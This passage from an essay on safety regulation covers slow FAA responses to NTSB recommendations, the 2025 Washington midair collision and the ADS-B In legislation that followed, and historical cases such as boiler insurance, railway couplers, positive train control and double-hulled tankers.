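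Barrage collected the agencies' correspondence on 4,810 recommendations and used 3,953 of them in the main analysis. The analysis estimated how the odds of an acceptable response varied with the airline industry's growth in the same year and the year before, adjusting for growth in the whole economy, deaths in air crashes and the president's party. When the industry's growth in the previous year was 8 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the odds were about 1.2 times as high, and the share of recommendations accepted was 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Growth in the wider economy made no clear difference.

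Deaths had an effect of similar size. An extra 100 deaths in a year was associated with a 2.6-point rise in the share of that year's recommendations that were accepted, and a 1.8-point rise for the next year's. This gives the tombstone charge only a little support, since a crash killing 100 people raised acceptance from about 80% to 83%.

Those estimates are uncertain. Barrage labelled the paper preliminary and incomplete, and the yearly analysis covers only 33 years. The NTSB may also make different recommendations after a major crash, perhaps more urgent or easier to carry out, so the FAA could accept more of them without becoming more willing. In a separate analysis of the FAA's repair orders, the deaths of September 2001 alone produced a misleading result, and Barrage does not report repeating the main analysis without them. If the estimates are roughly right, neither slumps nor crashes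 change the FAA's answers enough to explain delays of several decades.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

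In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), chair of the NTSB, described to Congress the events that led to the collision. About 90 seconds before it, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, both helicopters and aeroplanes. He had asked the jet to switch to a runway whose approach crossed a helicopter route. When he told the helicopter crew about the jet, the instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye. Five aeroplanes were approaching in the dark, so the crew may have been looking at another one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind that".

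The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the helicopter route's limit of 200 feet. The NTSB calculates in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to that runway. The gap was even smaller farther from the bank, and the route had no marked edge to keep helicopters close to the bank.

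The jet also lacked ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and shows them to the pilots. Since 2020, the FAA has required aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions with ADS-B Out. In 2021, after two sightseeing floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, the NTSB recommended requiring both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The jet had an older collision warning system, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend below 900 feet.

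The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA. The agency had placed the helicopter route too close to the runway approach and had not regularly reviewed it or acted on recommendations about the collision risk there. It had also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to adopt ADS-B In only as a contributing factor. It made 50 new recommendations and wrote to the FAA about them on 17 February (NTSB, 2026).

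Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Many of these encounters may have been within the rules, because pilots can agree to keep apart by eye. In 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, about one for every 11,000 take-offs and landings.

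Much of this fits Turner's account. Airlines, controllers, the FAA and the Army each had part of the evidence, and nobody combined it. The airline, PSA, was paying attention to the airport, but because of mistakes involving its aircraft on the ground there. The Army did not monitor how its helicopters actually flew, because nobody had funded a programme to do it. In 2022 the FAA introduced a new process for reviewing close encounters, but stopped using it after three months to revise it and had still not introduced it nationally when the NTSB finished its report.

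There were also signs of what Vaughan described. About half of the 523 helicopter flights that used that part of the route over 13 months exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The NTSB thought controllers had come to expect pilots to avoid other aircraft by sight because this had worked so many times before.

Air traffic controller training is an example of the problem that worried Kletz. After two midair collisions in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to teach controllers about those accidents. All three companies did, but the FAA replied that it already taught "threat and error management", a general method for spotting risks. The NTSB closed the case in 2023, rating the FAA's response unacceptable. When investigators interviewed the Washington controllers after the collision, none of them knew the term or the ideas behind it.

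### What changed afterwards

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB asked it to close part of the route when jets were using the crossing runway, and three days later the FAA removed that section from its charts altogether. It could do this on its own authority, without making anyone buy equipment.

ADS-B In has taken much longer. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own version, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. In July, the NTSB was still pressing the two chambers to reconcile the two bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

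Congressional leaders announced an agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. Aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). ADS-B In is more useful if every aircraft nearby is broadcasting, so the bill also limits the military's exemption from broadcasting. Routine and proficiency flights would no longer qualify (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*), but special high-security missions still would (Funk, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*).

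Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. If it becomes law, the deadline will fall almost seven years after the collision and about ten years after the 2021 recommendation.

### Was the danger obvious beforehand?

Warnings look clearer after an accident than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

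In 2024, several of the usual measures would not have helped a regulator pick out Washington from hundreds of other airports, although its count of 15,214 close encounters looks damning today. Of the 8,781 records added to the FAA's database of reported near misses between 1987 and early 2021, 30 were near this airport. Pilots received automatic collision warnings to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked Washington 114th of 257 airports. Neither the airline nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had identified a heightened risk of collisions with helicopters.

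In April 2024 an airline captain reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that nobody had mentioned, and suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters over the river. At the time, this was one of 33 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport since 1988, or about one a year, and it looks like a prediction only in hindsight.

The same caution applies to recommendations. If the FAA gave an unacceptable response to about a fifth of the 3,953 recommendations in Barrage's main analysis, that is roughly 770 recommendations. We remember the few that a later crash seemed to vindicate. To judge the FAA's decisions fairly, we would need to know how many of the others would have prevented harm and what they would have cost.

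Some of the danger could have been recognized before the accident, though. The low rate of collision warnings was misleading because the system gives no instructions below 900 feet, where helicopters and landing jets came closest. Anyone who knew how the system worked could have seen that gap in the data. The FAA could also have calculated the 75-foot separation from its own charts, without any near-miss reports.

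### Disasters without rules and rules without disasters

If disasters moved rules by themselves, the wait after each one should be fairly short. The table gives some American examples.

| Accident | Safety measure | Rule | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supertankers, 1969 | Inert gas | 1974, for large new tankers | 4 to 5 years |
| Airliner hits a Virginia mountain, 1974 | Ground-proximity warning | 1974 | 2 weeks |
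| Midair collision, San Diego, 1978 | Onboard collision warning | 1987, ordered by Congress | 9 years |
| TWA 800, 1996 | Less flammable fuel tanks | 2008, for existing aircraft | 12 years |
| Colgan Air, 2009 | Better pilot training | 2013 | Nearly 5 years |
| Washington, 2025 | ADS-B In | None by 7 December 2026 | 22 months so far |

The two-week wait is misleading because the FAA had been under pressure to act before the crash. Washington Monthly reports that the NTSB had repeatedly asked for ground-proximity warnings, which tell pilots they are flying too low. The FAA had still not required them after a TriStar airliner flew into the Everglades in 1972, killing about 100 people. In 1973 the agency said that the device was not yet perfected and would cost $11,000 per aircraft, or roughly $50,000 in 2007 prices. That was less than half its lowest estimate for adding inerting to an existing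 airliner. It adopted the rule after a crash in Virginia killed 92 people. The crash probably did hasten the rule, but the device was also affordable and the FAA had already studied it.

The San Diego collision killed 144 people but did not lead to a rule on collision warnings. Pilots wanted a system in the cockpit and controllers wanted one on the ground, and neither was ready. Congress acted only after another collision, over the Los Angeles suburb of Cerritos in 1986, killed 82.

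Fuel tanks exploded after lightning struck a Pan Am 707 in 1963 and an Iranian 747 in 1976. The FAA still did not require inerting, because it considered the systems of the time too heavy and expensive. An explosion on the tanker *Bidwell* in 1932 persuaded the ship's owner to inert its fleet, but no government made this a requirement in response.

A disaster can even interrupt work on a rule. The FAA had been revising its standards for pilot training since 1999 and had just proposed new ones when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had reacted wrongly to a stall, and investigators cited gaps in the airline's training. According to Claims Journal, the FAA then effectively withdrew its proposal to work on it further. Congress ordered the agency to produce a rule, but it missed the deadline. The FAA issued the rule in 2013 and gave airlines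 until 2019 to comply.

Some rules are adopted without a disaster. The FAA required ADS-B Out mainly to modernise air traffic control, which was also expected to let it handle more flights. Governments agreed to limit halon because scientists had measured damage to the ozone layer. Wales required sprinklers in new homes after a long political campaign rather than a single large fire.

We can't tell from these examples how often disasters lead to rules, because they are well-known cases and accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget. A proper test would start with a list of all serious accidents and all proposed fixes, including those that nobody adopted.

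Home fires kill more than 2,000 Americans a year, but usually one or two at a time, so they rarely produce a focusing event that supporters of sprinklers can point to. Supporters instead relied mostly on statistics and the 2007 economic study, which helped change the model code but did not persuade most states to require sprinklers.

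## What has made adoption faster?

In the nineteenth century, American insurers got factory owners to install sprinklers and repair boilers before most laws required it. In 1893 Congress set a deadline for railways to fit safer couplings and brakes, and in 2008 it set one for automatic train braking. In 1990 the United States acted alone in requiring double hulls on oil tankers, and most of the world followed.

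### Insurers who sent inspectors

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. The insurer refused. Allen and other mill owners then founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. Other "factory mutuals" followed in New England. They inspected the mills they covered, turned away owners who would not meet their standards, and returned part of the premium after a year with few fires. When automatic sprinklers went on sale in the 1870s, the mutuals tested them and pressed their members to install them. FM Global, whose laboratory tested low-oxygen air, grew out of these companies.

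A mill owner who bought sprinklers got most of the benefit, because he owned the building and stock and his premium fell. Mills also burned often enough for the mutual insurers to learn quickly what worked. These insurers had already selected careful owners, so their low losses don't show clearly how much the sprinklers helped.

Boiler owners took longer to believe that they could prevent accidents. American boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people. The following year, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to Carrier Management (2023), they planned to work out why boilers failed, set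 standards, inspect regularly, and sell insurance to encourage owners to accept the inspections.

The idea of combining boiler inspection with insurance came partly from Britain. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes a Manchester association that inspected boilers but did not cover losses. In 1859, another British company became the first to add an insurance policy.

In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers, 363 of them from the inside, and reported 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous. These figures come from HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), a reprint of an old Scientific American report. By comparison, 170 boilers exploded in the whole country in all of 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Hartford's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.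 Most dangerous defects evidently did not soon lead to an explosion, so we can't count each repair as a disaster prevented.

The number of explosions nearly doubled, from about 90 a year in the 1850s to 170 in 1880, fourteen years after Hartford opened. This doesn't mean inspection failed, because industry was using far more boilers by then and Hartford covered only some of them, about 2,500 in 1869. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports slight damage to one of those 2,500 in a month, but a month is too short to judge. A fair test would compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers over many years, and allow for the insurer's freedom to refuse the worst ones.

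Insurers also could not impose standards on owners who chose not to buy insurance. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state made boiler rules compulsory in 1907. Other states wrote different rules, which was awkward for manufacturers who sold boilers across state lines. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers responded with a model code in 1914. Munich Re's *The history of HSB* recounts that Hartford's own standards had already become common specifications for boilers, which prepared the way for the code.

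Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century, partly because of insurers. Better steel, safer designs and state inspection also helped, and electric motors replaced many small steam engines. I think insurers helped most before 1914, by showing that explosions had causes an inspector could find and by developing standards that states could later enforce.

### Railway couplings and brakes

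In the 1880s, American railroad workers joined most freight cars by hand. A man stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into place and dropped in a pin to hold it. To slow the train, brakemen walked along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car.

Better equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted the automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. The automatic brake did not work well on long freight trains until Westinghouse modified it in about 1887, after trials in Iowa. Ely Janney's coupler, which locked when two cars met, became the industry's preferred type at about the same time.

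Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railways began to buy air brakes and automatic couplers before any federal law required them, because the equipment made railways more productive as well as safer. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80% of its freight cars, according to notes published by Stanford University. But only about a quarter of the country's railway equipment had automatic couplers by 1893. Railways constantly exchanged cars, and a new coupler was of limited use when the next car had an old one, so each company had a reason to wait for the others.

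The U.S. Safety Appliance Act of March 1893, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, gave railways until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers to every car used between states, and power brakes to enough cars for the driver to control the train. A company that had enough cars with power brakes could refuse cars without power brakes from other lines, so a slow company risked losing business. The fine was $100 for each violation.

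The Act also made accidents more expensive for railways. Courts often denied compensation to injured workers on the grounds that they had knowingly accepted the danger. The Act barred a railway from using that defence if it was breaking the equipment rules. Compensation had been small. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

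The regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, used its power to extend the deadline. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, dates full compliance to August 1900, more than seven years after the Act. The rates below come from his figures for deaths and injuries while coupling and uncoupling cars.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
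|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 1.73 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 1.13 | 35 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 0.91 | 29 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 0.63 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 0.70 | 11 |

More than half of the fall in the death rate came in the first year, too soon for the law to explain much of that drop. A severe economic slump began in 1893, and railways have fewer accidents when there is less traffic. Leaving out that first year, deaths per 1,000 men fell by 38% between 1894 and 1908, and injuries by 68%. The injury figures are stronger evidence of the law's effect because there were thousands of injuries a year, and they fell fastest as railways finished fitting the couplers. Better reporting may also have hidden some of the improvement.

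In Aldrich's figures, the rate of coupling deaths among trainmen fell by more than half in the United States between 1889 and 1901, but by only about a fifth in Britain, where railways still coupled by hand. This supports the view that automatic couplers made a difference. Even so, the American rate in 1901 was slightly higher than the British one, at 0.78 per 1,000 against 0.74.

Between 1889 and 1901, the combined death rate from coupling and braking among American trainmen fell by 2.17 per 1,000, but their death rate from all causes fell by only 1.17, so the rate from other causes must have risen. Aldrich thinks later safety rules for locomotives and cars had little effect, and that laws raising the cost of accidents to employers mattered far more. A worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before a 1908 liability law and about $2,000 after it.

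### Automatic train braking

Positive train control (PTC) can stop a train when its driver makes a mistake. A computer in the locomotive receives speed limits and permission to proceed by radio, tracks the train's position, and continually calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver ignores a warning, the computer applies the brakes.

After a 1969 collision at Darien, Connecticut, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended only a study of automatic control at places where passenger trains had to meet other trains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. That was in 1970. The NTSB did not ask for PTC to be required on all commuter and intercity passenger routes until 1997, so NTSB (2021) overstates the delay when it says the agency had called for PTC for more than 50 years. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) replied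 to the 1997 request that the technology was too expensive, and that higher costs could push passengers onto less safe forms of transport.

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles missed a red signal, probably while texting, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress was already considering a bill to require positive train control (PTC), partly because a chlorine leak had killed nine people in 2005. The president signed it five weeks after the crash. The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install PTC on their main passenger routes and on the busier freight routes that carried toxic gases.

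The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) estimated that its positive train control (PTC) rule would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in safety benefits, using a 3% discount rate. At 7%, the figures were $9.5 billion and $440 million, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010). The rule therefore cost about $20 to $22 for each dollar of safety benefit, compared with about $1.50 for the airliner fuel tank rule. The FRA expected maintenance alone to cost $850 million a year and PTC to prevent about $90 million of harm a year, so the costs would have exceeded the safety benefits even if the equipment had been free.

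KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reports that crashes the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought positive train control (PTC) could have prevented had killed 298 people since 1969, or about six a year. About 95% of American railway deaths involve pedestrians on the tracks or vehicles at crossings, which PTC does not prevent. Reason's *Fatal Amtrak Crash a Reminder of Congress' Misaligned Rail Safety Priorities* criticises Congress for choosing an expensive response to the last well-publicised crash over cheaper measures against more ordinary ones. On these figures, the criticism is justified.

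Most railways missed the first deadline, largely because the system Congress required was still being developed. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) lists more than 20 major components, many of them undeveloped when the law passed. Railways had to equip 18,000 locomotives and 38,000 trackside units, and one company's locomotives had to work on another's track. By the end of 2012, the railways had spent $2.8 billion but finished fewer than 1% of the locomotives. Commuter railways struggled to obtain radio frequencies. The communications regulator asked companies to stop building radio towers while it decided how to review the towers' environmental effects. The FRA had ten specialists and a supervisor to approve safety plans from 37 railways, and each plan was likely to be hundreds of pages long.

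In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had installed their equipment by then. GAO later reported that almost all of them needed the extra time. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion on 57,536 route miles. The total cost was about $14 billion.

The extensions probably led to deaths. Amtrak trains crashed on lines where workers were still installing PTC, in Washington State in December 2017 and in South Carolina in February 2018, killing five people in total. But rushing the installation could also have been dangerous. After a collision killed 40 people in China in 2011, investigators found that the railway had not tested its train control system enough.

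The rush also cost the railways money. They took some locomotives out of service twice, once to start installing equipment and again when the software was ready. Nearly all of them also added PTC on top of their existing signals, the most practical way to meet the deadline. A more advanced system could have let them run trains closer together and save fuel. The FRA thought such improvements might eventually be worth $4 billion a year. The railways doubted that estimate, but a quarter of it would have covered the maintenance costs.

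It is too early to say how much safer PTC has made American railways. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* (Rush and Moscoso, 2026) reports that the train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but that figure covers many kinds of accident and includes years before PTC was running. Rush and Moscoso work for the freight railways' association. PTC covers only a little over 40% of the network.

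### Double hulls

The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 cost Exxon about $3.5 billion for the clean-up, environmental damage and fines. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased the liability of tanker owners and required double hulls, which leave a gap of two or three metres between the cargo and the sea. The requirement applied to new tankers almost at once. Existing single-hulled ships had to leave American trade on dates that depended on their age and size, starting in 1995. Most had to leave by 2010, but some exceptions lasted until 2015.

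As with its inert gas rule of 1974, the United States could act alone because few owners would give up its ports. IMO followed in 1992 with a rule for tankers ordered from July 1993, and it later brought forward the retirement of single-hulled ships after two large spills in Europe. Devanney gives the share of tankers above 50,000 tonnes with double hulls:

| Year | Share with double hulls |
|---|---|
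| 1995 | 9% |
| 1998 | 20% |
| 2001 | 42% |
| 2004 | 61% |

Devanney accepts that a double hull can prevent a spill if the damage is shallow, and that double sides can hold a lot of leaking oil if the hole is below the waterline. But he thinks Congress chose the wrong remedy, because double hulls left crews with far more steel to protect from rust. On a 260,000-tonne tanker, the coated area in the ballast tanks rose from 25,000 square metres in the oldest designs to 225,000 with a double hull. Neglecting this coating leads to the leaks and explosions that he wants inert gas to prevent.

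He would have spent the money on thicker steel, smaller cargo tanks, a second engine and inert gas in the ballast tanks, which he estimates would together cost about as much as double hulls. He is promoting his own design, and a double hull is much easier for an inspector or a politician to check than sturdy construction. But his point about rust is still serious, because neglected ballast tanks were already causing spills before 1990.

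Tankers spilled an average of about 42,000 tons of oil a year from 1995 to 2004, almost a tenth of the level in the late 1970s. Double hulls can't explain most of that fall, since they were a minority for most of the period. Devanney credits inspections by oil companies and port states, which became much stricter after Exxon's losses. He also notes that tankers spilled slightly more oil in 2000–2003 than in 1995–1998, although the share of double hulls had grown. That is weak evidence against double hulls, because the *Prestige*, a single-hulled tanker that sank off Spain in 2002, could account for the increase by itself.

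### Designs, deadlines and old equipment

| Case | Who applied the pressure | Did a working design exist? | What happened to old equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and boilers | Insurers, then states | Yes | Insurers inspected it and could refuse cover |
| Couplers and freight brakes | Congress | Yes | Railways had to convert or retire it |
| Positive train control | Congress | Only in part | Railways had to convert it on the routes covered |
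| Double hulls | Congress, then IMO | Yes | Owners had to retire it by a set age or date |

A working design did not guarantee that an industry would meet its deadline. Congress gave railways just under five years to fit couplers and brakes, and they took about seven and a half. It gave them just over seven years to install positive train control (PTC), and they took about twelve. In the 1890s they were fitting more than a million cars with equipment already in use on many railways, while development and testing caused much of the delay with PTC.

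All four efforts dealt with old equipment, unlike IMO's 2016 inert gas rule or the American model code for home sprinklers. Retrofitting was practical for a railway car, but adding a second hull to a tanker seldom made sense, so Congress set retirement dates instead. Retirement was slower, but it gave owners years to plan and let them keep using ships they had already paid for.

Congress could have paid for more research on positive train control (PTC) before setting a date. The FRA told Congress in 2004 that it expected PTC to become more affordable, but the cost was still about 20 times the safety benefit when the agency wrote the rule. The FAA had done better with fuel tanks by having its own engineers look for a cheaper system. Railway engineers might not have found a cheaper system, but a few years of work on shared software and radio equipment would have cost little compared with $14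 billion.

The double hull law was also more rigid than it needed to be. The PTC law listed the accidents a system had to prevent and let railways choose the technology, and the FAA's fuel tank rule limited flammability without requiring nitrogen. IMO accepted designs that protected the sea as well as a double hull did. One of these, the mid-deck tanker, has a horizontal deck partway down the cargo tanks. This lowers the pressure of the oil at the bottom, so if the ship runs aground, seawater tends to flow in instead of oil flowing out. The United States did not accept the design, which discouraged owners elsewhere from ordering one.
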